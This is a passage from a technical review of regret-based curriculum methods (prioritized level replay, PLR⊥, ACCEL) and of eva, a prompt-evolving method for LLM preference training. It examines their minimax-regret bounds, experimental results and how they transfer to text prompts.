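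The requirement that every action keep a minimum probability is also awkward for text. If the actions are tokens and the solver picks one at random a thousandth of the time, the minimum probability ζ is 2 × 10^−8, and about 39 per cent of 500-token responses contain at least one random token. The constant ℓ contains a term in 1/ζ², which is 2.5 × 10^15. Bounds of this kind are usually pessimistic, so these numbers do not show that training on prompts will fail to converge, but they do mean that a developer cannot use the theorem to decide how long to train.

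Even a solver with minimax regret on the whole list would have a guarantee only for the prompts on that list. Jiang and colleagues (2021) warn that their methods cannot be expected to produce robust policies if the free parameters define a set of environments too unlike the ones the policy will meet. Replacing listed prompts during training, as in the practical algorithm of Monette and colleagues, widens the coverage, but the proof requires a fixed list. A language model that writes new prompts could reach far more of the set, but training would again be a game between two neural networks, for which no comparable convergence result is available.

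## Replaying and editing high-regret environments

PAIRED's generator has to learn to build useful levels, and it adapts slowly to changes in the solver because it changes only through gradient steps. *Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) introduced a method (PLR) that takes less compute. PLR generates levels at random, records how much the solver could still learn from each one, and returns to the most promising. Later work gave PLR a minimax-regret guarantee, and then added small edits to the levels already found.

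### How prioritized level replay works

PLR requires only that levels share the same underlying rules, that each level has an identifier (such as the random seed that produced it), and that the simulator can rebuild a level from its identifier. Training repeats four steps.

1. The algorithm decides at random whether to draw a new level from the generator or an old one from a buffer, which is a stock of levels the solver has already played.
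2. The solver plays an episode on that level and learns from it.
3. The algorithm gives the level a score that estimates how much the solver could still learn there. In the original version, the score is the average size of the gap between the return the solver predicted and the return it obtained.
4. The algorithm ranks the levels in the buffer by score and updates the probability of replaying each one.

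The replay probability of level i combines its score with its staleness, the number of episodes since the solver last played it:

P_replay(i) = (1 − ρ) · P_S(i) + ρ · P_C(i)

P_S(i) = (1/rank_i)^(1/β) / Σ_j (1/rank_j)^(1/β)

P_C(i) = (c − C_i) / Σ_j (c − C_j)

The level with the highest score has rank 1. A smaller temperature β makes the algorithm favour high-ranked levels more strongly. The current episode number is c, the level was last played in episode C_i, and ρ is the weight on staleness. Staleness matters because a score describes the solver when it last played the level. A level that was too hard 10,000 episodes ago may now be ideal, but its score won't change until the solver replays it.

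Here is an example with four levels at episode 100, with ρ = 0.3.

| Level | Score | Last episode | P_C | P_S (β = 1) | P_replay (β = 1) | P_replay (β = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 95 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.351 | 0.632 |
| B | 0.40 | 85 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.213 | 0.106 |
| C | 0.10 | 80 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.172 | 0.076 |
| D | 0.05 | 40 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.264 | 0.186 |

Level D has the lowest score but the second-highest replay probability because the solver has not played it for 60 episodes. Only the order of the scores matters. If A's score were 60 instead of 0.60, every probability would stay the same, so one extreme score cannot dominate replay. Jiang and colleagues also tried probabilities proportional to the scores, which gave similar normalised returns but a larger gap between training and test performance.

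When the number of possible levels is unlimited, the buffer has a maximum size. Once it is full, the algorithm compares each new level with the stored level that has the lowest replay probability, and replaces the stored level if the new one has a higher score. In the example, a new level with a score of 0.30 would replace C. Level D has a lower score than C but a higher replay probability, so it would stay and would probably be rescored soon. The buffer must not be too small. In one environment tested in Jiang's doctoral thesis, *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023), PLR beat uniform sampling from all levels at every buffer size except the smallest, 500.

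According to Jiang and colleagues, prediction errors identify useful levels because a solver sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails on a level at the edge of its ability, so its predictions are often wrong. On a level it cannot solve, it fails every time and soon predicts this correctly, so the score is low. In two maze environments with levels of known difficulty, replay shifted towards harder levels during training, although the plots show only one run per environment. In the harder environment, a solver trained with PLR on 6,000 levels did better on test levels than one trained on levels sampled uniformly from about 4 billion.

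The main test used Procgen, a set of 16 video games that generate their own levels. With 200 training levels per game, PLR raised the average normalised return on unseen levels by 28 per cent over uniform sampling, and the gain was statistically significant in 10 of the games. Combining PLR with a method that varies the images raised the gain to 76 per cent. The gains appeared only when replay used both scores and staleness. Recent methods, including *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) and *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026), still choose levels for replay this way.

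### A game with two teachers

The original PLR had no guarantee like PAIRED's. In *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, Jiang and colleagues supplied one by treating both methods as cases of a single game, the dual curriculum game. The solver faces two teachers: a generator that makes new levels and a curator that chooses among existing ones. The solver gets the curator's level θ₁ with probability p and the generator's level θ₂ with probability 1 − p, so it maximises

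p · U(π, θ₁) + (1 − p) · U(π, θ₂),

where U is the expected return. PAIRED has a generator that maximises regret and no curator. PLR has a random generator and a curator, which the theory takes to be a regret maximiser.

The main theorem shows that a Nash equilibrium of the dual game is also an approximate equilibrium of each simpler game with only one teacher. If B is the largest possible difference between the two teachers' objectives, a player who alone changes strategy can gain at most 2B(1 − p) when the curator is the only teacher, and at most 2Bp when the generator is.

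A corollary applies this to PLR. Suppose all returns lie between B⁻ and B⁺, and let R* be the smallest worst-case regret that any policy can achieve. At equilibrium, the solver's worst-case regret satisfies

R* ≤ worst-case regret ≤ R* + 2(B⁺ − B⁻)(1 − p).

The paper's main text is misleading on two points. It gives the corollary as a lower bound, with the worst-case regret at least R* minus the extra term, which is true of every policy because R* is the minimum. The proof in the appendix instead limits how far the solver's worst-case regret can be above R*. The main text also recommends setting p to 0, although p in the corollary is the share of levels chosen for high regret, and the appendix states that the approximation improves as the number of random episodes falls.

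A shorter argument, derived here and not taken from the paper, shows where the extra term comes from. At equilibrium, the solver has the best possible average return on the mixture of levels. Switching to a minimax-regret policy might raise its return on the curator's levels, but only if it lowered its return on the random levels by enough to cancel the benefit. The loss on random levels can't exceed B⁺ − B⁻, so the gain on the curator's levels can't exceed

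((1 − p)/p) · (B⁺ − B⁻).

The minimax-regret policy has regret of at most R* on the curator's levels, so the solver's regret there is at most R* plus this amount. The curator picks the levels where the solver's regret is largest, so the same limit holds on every level. When p is at least 0.5, this limit is at least as tight as the published bound. At p = 0.9, the published bound lets regret exceed R* by up to 20 per cent of the return range, and the shorter argument lowers that to 11 per cent. At p = 0.5, the value used in the paper's experiments, both bounds allow an excess of the entire range and therefore guarantee nothing.

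Random levels can do this much harm in a game constructed in the appendix, where the excess grows in proportion to 1 − p. The version below uses the appendix's formulas with 100 levels and p = 0.5. The solver cannot tell which level it is on.

| Policy | Return on level 1 | Return on level 2 | Return on each of the other 98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert on level 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Expert on level 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
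| Generalist favouring level 1 | 0.52 | 0 | 0.26 |
| Generalist favouring level 2 | 0 | 0.52 | 0.26 |

Choosing between the two experts at random gives the smallest worst-case regret, 0.50. But suppose half of training uses levels 1 and 2, chosen for their high regret, and half uses random levels. An expert then averages 0.255 and a generalist 0.26, so training favors the generalists. A solver that chooses between the generalists at random averages 0.26 on level 1, where the best possible score is 1. Its worst-case regret is therefore 0.74, which is 0.24 above the minimum.

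### Learning only from replayed levels

The extra term disappears when p = 1, but PLR still needs random levels to fill its buffer. Jiang and colleagues therefore let the solver play each new level once to score it, without learning from it, and train the solver on the level later if the curator selects it. They call this version PLR⊥, or robust PLR. They also replaced the original score with estimates of regret, because the guarantee requires a curator that maximises regret.

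The practical curator still differs from the one in the theorem. It can choose only among levels that the random generator has already produced, and it makes a share ρ of its choices by staleness (0.3 in the maze experiments and 0.7 in car racing). If we count the staleness choices as a second teacher and assume that all other choices maximise regret, the shorter argument limits the excess to 43 per cent of the return range in the mazes but gives no useful limit for car racing. The excess is zero if every level in the buffer has equally high regret, because staleness then changes only the order in which the solver sees them.

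The experiments compared five main training methods. The maze figures are average returns on eight test mazes after 250 million training steps. The car-racing figures are average returns on 20 replicas of Formula One tracks, for solvers trained on tracks that the generator drew using 12 control points. A car earns up to 1,000 points for completing a track and loses a little at every step.

| Training method | Mazes | Car racing |
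|---|---|---|
| Random levels | 0.4 | 341 |
| PAIRED | 0.2 | 19 |
| PAIRED with replay (REPAIRED) | 0.4 | 293 |
| PLR | 0.5 | 408 |
| PLR⊥ | 0.6 | 534 |

PLR and PLR⊥ used the same kind of regret estimate and the same replay rate, so comparing them isolates the effect of skipping updates on new levels. In car racing, PLR⊥ clearly did better, scoring 126 points more with half as many gradient updates. The maze result is weaker because the standard errors are about 0.1, as large as the difference between the two methods. Jiang and colleagues report a significant advantage for PLR⊥ when both methods make the same number of updates, but this required training PLR⊥ for 500 million steps, which brought its average to 0.7. "Training on less data" therefore means fewer updates per episode played, not necessarily less computation.

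REPAIRED combines PAIRED's generator with replay. Both teachers maximise regret, so the theorem gives the method an exact minimax-regret guarantee at equilibrium. In car racing, however, it did worse than training on random levels. PAIRED did far worse than REPAIRED because its generator learned to produce simple tracks that happened to favour the antagonist. The guarantee applies only at equilibrium, so it does little to predict how well a method will perform when its generator is this difficult to train.

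The quality of the random levels also matters. These maze experiments allowed at most 25 walls per maze. With up to 50, agents trained only on random levels solved most of the test mazes almost perfectly after 500 million steps, leaving little for replay to improve. PAIRED did worse than training on random levels when both could use up to 50 walls. Dennis and colleagues had compared PAIRED with training on random mazes of at most 25 walls, so that limit may account for part of the advantage they reported for PAIRED.

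### Editing high-regret levels

Replay can only preserve levels that the generator produces. In a large design space, few random levels are at the edge of the solver's ability, especially once the solver is good. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder et al., 2022) addresses this problem with ACCEL (Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels), which builds on PLR⊥.

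In most rounds, ACCEL replays a level from the buffer and trains the solver on it. It then makes a few small changes to the level, such as adding or removing walls or moving the goal. The solver plays the edited level without learning from it, so that ACCEL can estimate the solver's regret. The edited level enters the buffer only if this estimate is high enough, and ACCEL can later edit it again. In the remaining rounds, ACCEL draws a new level from the generator and scores it, as in PLR⊥. The generator can produce only empty rooms, because successive edits add the complexity.

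ACCEL's main assumption is that levels that differ slightly have similar regret. If that holds, small edits to one high-regret level can help find others. As an illustration calculated for this report, suppose a difficult maze needs walls on five particular tiles out of 169. A generator that places 25 walls at random on different tiles covers all five about once in 20,000 mazes. An editor that adds one wall at a time, keeping each correct one and discarding the others, needs about 390 edits on average. But the editor can identify a correct wall only if that wall raises the estimated regret, so it has no guidance if regret stays flat until all five are in place.

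The main experiments used mazes and a simulated two-legged robot walking over stumps, pits, stairs and rough ground. The maze figures below are the average share of trials solved in 12 test environments, and the robot figures are average returns in six test environments. A return of about 300 counts as solving the terrain.

| Training method | Mazes solved | Robot's return |
|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 39% | −3 |
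| Random levels | 62% | 61 |
| PLR⊥ | 71% | 103 |
| ACCEL, same generator as PLR⊥ | 88% | 141 |
| ACCEL, starting from simple levels | 90% | 203 |

In mazes, ACCEL keeps nearly all of its gain over PLR⊥ when it starts from the same random levels, so editing must account for most of the gain. For the robot, starting from easy terrain helps more than editing does. The benefit of an easy start may be hard to reproduce where nobody knows what a simple level looks like, and Parker-Holder and colleagues point out that a level that is easy for the agent can be complicated to design. The maze averages include three environments that were also used to choose the training settings, but ACCEL also leads outside those three.

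Solvers trained on 15-by-15 mazes also attempted mazes of 51 by 51 tiles. ACCEL's solvers succeeded in 53 per cent of trials and PLR⊥'s in 25 per cent. At 101 by 101 tiles, success fell to about 8 per cent for ACCEL and 4 per cent for PLR⊥.

Another experiment replaced every edited level with an extra random one to test whether ACCEL benefits from the edits or just from scoring more levels. After 10,000 updates, solvers trained this way solved 58 per cent of test mazes on average, compared with 79 per cent for ACCEL. This is good evidence that edited levels are more useful than random ones in mazes, and indirectly supports the assumption of gradual change. When the editor was instead trained by reinforcement learning to raise the estimated regret, solvers reached 74 per cent, so the trained editor did no better than random edits.

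Individual mazes also became harder over successive edits. Parker-Holder and colleagues followed one maze through 63 generations of edits and tested solvers saved at four points in training. All four could solve the version from generation 27, but only the two trained longest did well on the one from generation 63.

On the robot task, ACCEL was also compared with POET, an earlier evolutionary method that trains a population of specialists, each paired with its own terrain. ACCEL trains a single solver and used less than 0.5 per cent as many simulation steps as POET. On randomly drawn terrain that met all three of POET's criteria for extreme difficulty, ACCEL's solver succeeded in 12 per cent of trials and PLR⊥'s in 1 per cent. On six terrains that POET had produced and solved, ACCEL's average success rate ranged from 0 to 12 per cent. This last comparison favours POET, which had to solve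 only one fixed version of each terrain, but it suggests that a single solver with low regret across many levels may be weak on the hardest ones.

### What changes when the levels are text

None of these experiments used text, so this comparison with prompts is an inference from how the algorithms work. Prompts easily meet PLR's basic requirements, because a developer can store a prompt exactly, present it again at any time and rank it against others. Replay and editing also depend on scoring that takes little compute, edited levels that remain valid, and regret that changes gradually.

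Scoring new levels takes much of the compute even in mazes. ACCEL replayed a stored level in 80 per cent of rounds and edited each one it replayed, so in 100 rounds the solver played 180 levels and learned from 80. This takes little compute for a small network in a simple simulator. With a language model, scoring a prompt may mean writing eight long responses and running a reward model on each, so at the same rates more than half of the responses would serve only to score prompts. Scores also go out of date. If the buffer holds 10,000 prompts and each update uses 128, a prompt waits 78 updates on average to be rescored.

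Developers may be able to reduce this overhead by also training the solver on the responses written to score new prompts, because the reason for not learning from new levels is weaker for prompts. In the 100-level example, the solver had to compromise between levels that it could not tell apart. An unrestricted solver doesn't have to compromise when the visible prompt determines how responses score, so it could learn from new prompts without weakening the guarantee, as long as the curator supplies some of the prompts. A solver with limited capacity would again have to compromise, and random prompts could pull it away from minimax regret.

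Whether an edited level stays valid depends on how the environment produces its score. A maze simulator applies the same rules after any edit. If a new wall cuts off the goal, true regret falls to zero, and an accurate estimate would keep the level out of the buffer. Editing a mathematics prompt, however, can make its stored answer wrong. Changing "What is 15 per cent of 80?" to "What is 15 per cent of 90?" changes the answer from 12 to 13.5, so the old answer key would mark every correct response wrong. Each edited prompt needs a new answer, and an error in that answer can make the prompt look valuable. A reward model needs no answer key, but an edit can still make a prompt contradictory, and a contradictory prompt may pass the regret filter for the same reason as one with no good answer.

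The most doubtful assumption is that small edits change a task gradually. "Write a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network" is a textbook exercise. Change "shortest" to "longest" and forbid visiting any point twice, and no efficient general method is known. A paraphrase, on the other hand, can replace almost every word and leave the task unchanged. The number of changed words is therefore a poor measure of how much the task has changed.

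Mazes can also change abruptly, since one wall can block the only path. ACCEL scores every edited level before using it, so abrupt changes make the search less efficient but don't make its results wrong, provided that the scores are reliable. The efficiency of editing depends on how often an edit to a high-regret prompt produces another high-regret prompt, compared with how often a newly written prompt has high regret. A developer can measure both rates before building a system around edits. The success rate of edits depends on the editor as well as the prompts. Swapping words at random will often produce nonsense, while a language model, which eva uses to rewrite prompts, can add a condition or change the setting and leave the rest of the task intact.

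Repeated editing can also make the buffer less varied. Parker-Holder and colleagues compared two buffers in a small grid world with lava. One held 4,000 levels and took in no new random levels, while the other held 10,000 and drew 10 per cent of its levels from the generator. In the smaller buffer, a larger share of the highest-scoring levels descended from ten originals, and its solver did worse on test levels. A buffer of edited prompts could likewise fill with many wordings of a few tasks. The replay formula would not prevent this, because it uses only each prompt's score and age, not how similar the prompts are.

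## eva, a prompt generator built on minimax regret

eva (Evolving Alignment via Asymmetric Self-Play) brings regret-based selection and editing to preference training. It finds the prompts on which the solver's responses differ most in score, has a language model rewrite them, and trains the solver on the rewritten versions. Ye and colleagues derive this procedure from a game with a minimax-regret solution, which makes eva the most explicit transfer of UED theory to preference training. Ye, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Guided Prompt Evolving in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, revised some of the mathematics and kept the method and the main results.

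### An objective for prompts and responses together

eva's objective treats the prompt distribution π_φ as something to optimise alongside the solver. The solver maximises the usual penalised reward on whatever prompts the generator supplies:

θ*(φ) ∈ argmax_θ E_{x∼π_φ}[E_{y∼π_θ}[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π_θ(·|x) ‖ π_base(·|x))].

The generator chooses its prompts with the resulting solver in view:

φ* ∈ argmax_φ R(π_φ, π_true; D, θ*(φ)).

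Here π_true is the distribution of prompts the solver will meet in use, D is the initial prompt set, and R measures how well the generator's prompts prepare the solver for π_true. If a developer knew π_true, R could simply measure how closely the generator's prompts match it. Because it is unknown, Ye and colleagues use regret instead, which the generator maximises and the solver minimises:

Regret(π_φ, π_θ) = E_{x∼π_φ}[E_{y∼π*}[r(x, y)] − E_{y∼π_θ}[r(x, y)]].

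The 2024 paper reverses the two terms, so its regret is never positive. Under that definition, the solver would minimise regret by scoring as badly as possible. The error does not affect the algorithm, which uses the absolute value. The 2025 version uses the sign given above and includes the KL penalty in r.

Ye and colleagues say that under mild assumptions, which they do not list, the solver follows a local minimax-regret policy at a local Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by making a small change to its own parameters. They cite earlier work in support and give no proof. A local equilibrium can still leave the solver weak on prompts the generator doesn't write. Suppose a generator writes only cooking questions, both at its current parameters and at all nearby ones, and the solver answers every cooking question as well as possible. Neither player can gain by a small change,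 but the solver may be very bad at chemistry.

The worst-case guarantee also depends on the order of play. The paper describes a sequential game in which the generator moves first, knowing that the solver will then optimise on its prompts. Taken literally, this game gives no such guarantee, a conclusion derived here rather than claimed in the paper. If the solver can reach zero regret on any set of prompts, the generator ends up with zero whatever it chooses, so repeating one easy question is as good a solution as any other. The guarantee requires an equilibrium in which the generator can still switch prompts after the solver has settled but would gain nothing by doing so.

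### Score, sample, rewrite, train

eva does not search for this equilibrium by gradient steps on the generator, because Ye and colleagues expect that direct gradient ascent on regret could make training unstable. It uses a simpler loop. In the offline version, one round covers a whole set of prompts, by default 10,000.

1. The solver writes several responses to each prompt and the reward model scores them. The highest score minus the lowest is the prompt's regret estimate.
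2. eva samples a quarter of the prompts, with probabilities proportional to these estimates.
3. A language model rewrites each sampled prompt four times in succession.
4. eva assembles a new training set, of which 80 per cent comes from the rewritten prompts and 20 per cent from the original ones.
5. The solver writes six responses to each prompt in the new set and trains on them.

For the last step, eva uses direct preference optimisation (DPO) by default, an algorithm that trains on pairs of responses. eva pairs the response with the highest reward score of the six with the one with the lowest, and DPO makes the first more likely relative to the second.

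If the estimates for three prompts are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the first draw picks them with probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent. Unlike in PLR, the probabilities depend on the size of each estimate and not only its rank, so a prompt with an unusually wide range of reward scores gets a correspondingly large share of the draws.

In UED terms, eva's "creator" combines a curator, which picks existing prompts, with a generator, which rewrites them. The rewriting instructions come from Evol-Instruct, a method that other researchers developed for supervised fine-tuning. Some instructions make a prompt harder by adding a constraint or requiring more reasoning steps, while others produce a new prompt inspired by the old one. In one example from the appendix, the original prompt is a request for C# code for a distributed transaction manager. The first three rewrites keep this task and add requirements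 such as unit tests. The fourth changes the task to drawing a flowchart of a system that manages microservices and then implementing it in Java. These edits therefore vary much more in size than edits that add or remove a wall in a maze.

### A buffer for online training

The offline version scores prompts once per round, so the estimates go out of date as the solver trains. The online version trains in three phases, works on batches of eight prompts, and keeps rewritten prompts in a buffer of 3,200. It also changes the estimate to the highest score minus the average.

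- Warm-up: the solver trains on original prompts only. After each batch, eva takes the four prompts with the highest estimates, writes four new versions of each, and adds these 16 to the buffer.
- Mix-up: once the buffer is full, half of each batch comes from the buffer, with higher estimates more likely, and half from the original set. eva continues to add 16 new prompts per batch and removes those the solver has trained on, along with the oldest.
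- Bootstrap: when the original prompts run out, every batch comes entirely from the buffer. eva now writes two versions of each of the top four prompts, which exactly replaces the eight that leave.

The paper gives the length of the warm-up as 400 steps, but at 16 prompts per step the buffer would be full after 200.

eva's buffer resembles PLR's, but eva discards a prompt once the solver has trained on it instead of returning to it. The stated settings imply that, at each step of the mix-up phase, 16 prompts enter the buffer and the solver trains on only four, so 12 others must be dropped. About three-quarters of the rewritten prompts in that phase are therefore never used to train the solver. Choosing well among them could achieve much of what a regret filter would, but the choice depends on an estimate for each prompt, and Ye and colleagues do not specify how a prompt that the solver has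 never answered gets one. The prompt might inherit its parent's estimate, or the solver might answer it first, but only the second method would amount to a filter.

### Win rates on Arena-Hard

The main experiments train Gemma-2-9B-it, an instruction-tuned Google model with 9 billion parameters, on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. An 8-billion-parameter reward model, ArmoRM, scores the responses. The main benchmark, Arena-Hard, has 500 difficult prompts taken from real user queries. A GPT-4 model determines the win rate by comparing each response with one from an older GPT-4 model. Before this training, the Gemma model scores 41.3 per cent.

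The table below gives Arena-Hard win rates for four offline algorithms. Each solver first trains on 10,000 human prompts, then has a second round on either eva's prompts or 10,000 new human prompts. (UltraFeedback's prompts are mostly, though not entirely, by people.)

| Algorithm | After first round | Second round with eva | Second round with new human prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 51.6 | 60.1 | 59.8 |
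| SPPO | 55.7 | 58.9 | 57.7 |
| SimPO | 52.3 | 60.7 | 54.6 |
| ORPO | 54.8 | 60.3 | 57.2 |

eva matches or beats new human prompts with every algorithm. For DPO, however, nearly all of the 8.5-point gain also appears when the second round uses new human prompts. The fair conclusion is that eva can replace a fresh batch of human prompts, which is valuable if such prompts are scarce.

These results appear to come from single runs, since the paper states one random seed, 42, and gives no spread across runs. With 500 questions, the sampling error on a win rate near 60 per cent is about 2 points if each question counts as a plain win or loss. The 0.3-point difference for DPO is therefore too small to be meaningful, but the 6.1-point difference for SimPO is harder to dismiss.

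Other benchmarks show smaller gains. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which adjusts win rates for response length, eva raised DPO only from 55.01 to 55.35, compared with 55.74 for new human prompts. The average length of Arena-Hard responses grew from 651 to 733 in the same round. Longer responses may account for some of the gain on Arena-Hard, but they do not explain why eva matched human prompts, since the human prompts lengthened responses almost as much, to 718.

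For online training, Ye and colleagues highlight RLOO, which scores each response against the average of the others for the same prompt. With eva, its win rate rises from 52.6 to 62.4, close to the 62.7 that RLOO reaches with six times as many human prompts. But the 62.4 run trained on 30,000 prompts in total, while the 52.6 baseline trained on 10,000. With 10,000 prompts each, eva scored 57.3, a gain of 4.7 points instead of 9.8. The results do not include a run of RLOO on 30,000 human prompts, which would show how much of the other 5.1 points comes from longer training.

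eva also uses more computation than plain DPO for the same number of prompts. In an offline round, the solver answers the old prompts so that eva can score them, then answers the new prompts for training. This requires about twice as many responses as plain DPO, in addition to the computation for rewriting the prompts.

It is also unclear which model rewrote the prompts. Ye and colleagues list two defaults for their rewriting software: Gemini 1.5 Pro for calls to Gemini, and Gemma-2-9B-it for models run through the Transformers library. Neither version of the paper links a particular result to either model. If Gemma rewrote the prompts, a 9-billion-parameter model improved itself using its own prompts and a reward model. If Gemini did, the headline comparison, in which the trained solver approaches Gemini 1.5 Pro's score on Arena-Hard, should be qualified by noting that a much larger model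 wrote the training prompts. In both cases the solver learns from its own responses, so Gemini's answers would not have entered the training data directly.

### What selection and rewriting contribute

Several further runs with DPO vary the second round and leave the first unchanged.

| Second-round prompts | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|
| Sampled by regret estimate, not rewritten | 55.3 |
| Highest regret estimates, not rewritten | 56.1 |
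| Chosen uniformly, then rewritten | 57.5 |
| Highest regret estimates, then rewritten | 59.5 |
| Sampled by regret estimate, then rewritten (eva) | 60.1 |

Rewriting adds 4.8 points when eva samples in proportion to its estimates. This probably overstates the effect of rewriting, because the solver had fewer prompts to train on in the runs without it. Those runs used only the selected subset, which by default is a quarter of the prompts.

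The comparison between 57.5 and 60.1 isolates the effect of adaptation, since both runs rewrite prompts but only the higher-scoring one selects them using the solver's current scores. Uniform selection also did worse on the other two benchmarks, which makes the 2.6-point difference more credible. This is the best evidence in the paper for adaptive prompts, but it is modest. The choice of rewriting method matters at least as much. When Ye and colleagues tried four sets of rewriting instructions with the same selection rule, win rates ranged from 57.2 to 60.6.

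The paper also reports that prompts became more complex. A Gemini model rated them on a five-point scale, and the average rose from 2.90 to 3.98 after three rounds. This mainly confirms that the rewriter followed its instructions, which ask it to make prompts harder. The growing share of mathematics and coding prompts is more informative. The instructions do not favour these subjects, so the shift suggests that the solver's scores influenced which prompts were selected, although some kinds of rewriting can also change a prompt's subject.

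### Diminishing returns over several rounds

A generator that keeps finding new weaknesses could continue improving the solver after a fixed set of prompts has run out. Experiments with more rounds give some support for this, but the gains shrink quickly. All figures are Arena-Hard win rates with DPO. The first round always uses human prompts.

| Prompts per round | Source after round 1 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
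|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | New human prompts | 51.6 | 59.8 | 61.2 | – |
| 10,000 | eva | 51.6 | 60.1 | 62.0 | 62.2 |
| 20,000 | New human prompts | 53.2 | 47.0 | 46.8 | – |
| 20,000 | eva | 53.2 | 59.5 | 60.0 | 61.4 |
| 60,000 | eva | 58.9 | 59.6 | 61.9 | – |

With 10,000 prompts per round, eva's successive gains are 8.5, 1.9 and 0.2 points. Ye and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for the shrinking gains. Responses written before a round begins match the solver less well as it changes, and networks can lose some of their ability to learn after long training. The prompts may also become too hard for the solver to answer well, or too unfamiliar for the reward model to judge.

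A second round of human prompts raised the win rate by 8.2 points with 10,000 prompts but lowered it by 6.2 with 20,000. It is unclear why more data of the same kind would lower the win rate, but the paper mentions that there was not enough time to search extensively for good training settings. eva's large lead with 20,000 prompts may therefore be due more to a badly tuned baseline than to the use of human prompts. These results also show that changes in the setup can affect the win rate more than any of eva's components do.

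### A rewriter that regret does not train

Unlike PAIRED's generator, eva's rewriter has fixed instructions and does not learn during training. It is not given the solver's responses or their scores, which Ye and colleagues name as the method's main weakness. Regret affects the new prompts only by determining which old ones are rewritten. Nothing in the loop trains the rewriter towards a best response to the solver, so there is no reason to expect the system to converge to the equilibrium in the paper's remark.

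Later systems do train the prompt writer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (2026) groups many of them as "asymmetric co-evolution", and *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) uses a common framework to compare how several of them reward the two players. In *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025), reinforcement learning updates both the proposer and the solver. Two more recent papers reach different conclusions about whether the two should learn together. Fan, Ye and Lin (2026), in *DARC*, attribute instability in such systems partly to the question writer's reward, which shifts whenever the solver changes. They train the question writer first, on fixed difficulty levels, and then the solver. They report an average improvement of 10.9 points over nine reasoning benchmarks and three base models. *INFUSER* (2026)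 trains the two together, and its 8-billion-parameter generator produced better results in mathematics and coding than a frozen generator with 32 billion parameters.

That second comparison suggests that eva would do better if it trained its rewriter. But INFUSER rewards its generator with an influence score rather than regret, and that score is intended to favour questions that improve the current solver. Both papers also test reasoning rather than open-ended preference tasks. Neither repeats eva's experiment, so they don't show how well its figures would replicate.

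ACCEL also ignores regret when it makes its random edits, but it filters the edited levels by estimated regret before the solver trains on them. Ye and colleagues describe this filter in their appendix, but their offline algorithm omits it. Rewritten prompts go straight into the training set, and eva scores them only when it chooses parents for the next round. A useless prompt therefore has few descendants, but the solver has already trained on it. The online version includes, as a trial, a step that generates several rewrites and continues from the best one. The example criterion for choosing the best is a grade for complexity and quality, which does not measure the solver's performance.

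The missing filter matters more with DPO than it would with GRPO. (This follows from the two formulas.) GRPO ignores a prompt if all its responses receive the same score. DPO's loss for a pair with preferred response y₊ and rejected response y₋ is

−log σ(β[log(π_θ(y₊|x)/π_ref(y₊|x)) − log(π_θ(y₋|x)/π_ref(y₋|x))]),

where π_ref is a fixed reference model. The reward scores decide which response is y₊ and which is y₋, and then drop out. A pair with scores of 0.72 and 0.71 pushes the solver as hard as one with scores of 0.90 and 0.20, even if the first difference is noise. Filtering would cost little here, because the solver already writes six responses to every new prompt and the reward model already scores them. eva could discard prompts with a narrow range at that point and would waste only the responses to those prompts.

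*Survive or Collapse* (2026) uses a separate part of the system for this decision. Its proposer writes a program and an input, and the computer runs the program to find the correct output. A data gate then accepts or rejects the task before training. Each accepted task therefore has a known answer, unlike a rewritten conversational prompt.

### Original prompts and the mixing bound

Under Jiang and colleagues' bound for two teachers, the solver's worst-case regret at equilibrium can exceed the smallest achievable value, R*, by at most 2(1 − p) times the range of scores, where p is the share of prompts from the regret-maximising teacher. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the maximum excess is 0.4 for eva's offline mix, in which 20 per cent of prompts are original. In the online mix-up phase, 50 per cent are original and the maximum excess is 1.0, which is the whole range of scores, so the bound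 provides no guarantee.

A tighter limit follows from the fact that regret is never negative. This argument is derived here and assumes that the score is the solver's whole objective. At equilibrium, no policy has lower average regret on the mixture than the solver. A minimax-regret policy would average at most R* there, so the solver does too. The regret-maximising teacher's prompts contribute p times the solver's regret on them to this average, and the original prompts contribute at least zero. The solver's regret on the teacher's prompts, which is also its worst-case regret, is therefore at most R*/p. This limit is 1.25R* for the offline mix and 2R* for the mix-up phase. For fully visible prompts and an unrestricted solver, R* is zero, so the original prompts do not increase worst-case regret.

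Both bounds, however, assume that the teacher maximises regret over all prompts. If the average regret on its prompts falls short of the maximum by g, the limit becomes R*/p + g. Because eva samples prompts in proportion to their regret, its shortfall could be large even if its regret estimates were perfect and the rewriter left regret unchanged. Suppose 9,999 prompts have a regret of 0.1 and one has a regret of 1. eva picks the highest-regret prompt in about one draw in a thousand, and the average regret of the prompts it draws is 0.101, a shortfall of 0.90. A true maximiser would choose that prompt every time until the solver improved on it.

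Proportional sampling may still be the better way to train. A batch containing only variants of one prompt would teach the solver little beyond that prompt, and when eva rewrote the prompts, sampling did slightly better than picking those with the highest estimates. But proportional sampling is a compromise between average and worst-case regret, and the minimax theorem does not apply to it.

### Average scores and worst-case regret

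None of the published experiments measures worst-case regret. Each benchmark score is an average over a fixed list of questions, and on Arena-Hard a complete failure on one question lowers the score by at most 0.2 points. A solver can therefore raise its win rate from 51.6 to 60.1 without improving on its worst prompts. Ye and colleagues concede that their approximation may not reach the exact equilibrium. They cite their comparison of selection scores as evidence of robustness, but that comparison uses the same averages.

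Tests outside the three main benchmarks come closest to checking for neglected areas. After a round of eva with DPO, accuracy fell from 18.50 to 17.96 per cent on GSM-Plus, a set of mathematics problems, and rose from 52.63 to 53.03 per cent on MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects. Accuracy did not collapse on either test, but there is no sign that the extra mathematics prompts improved mathematical accuracy.

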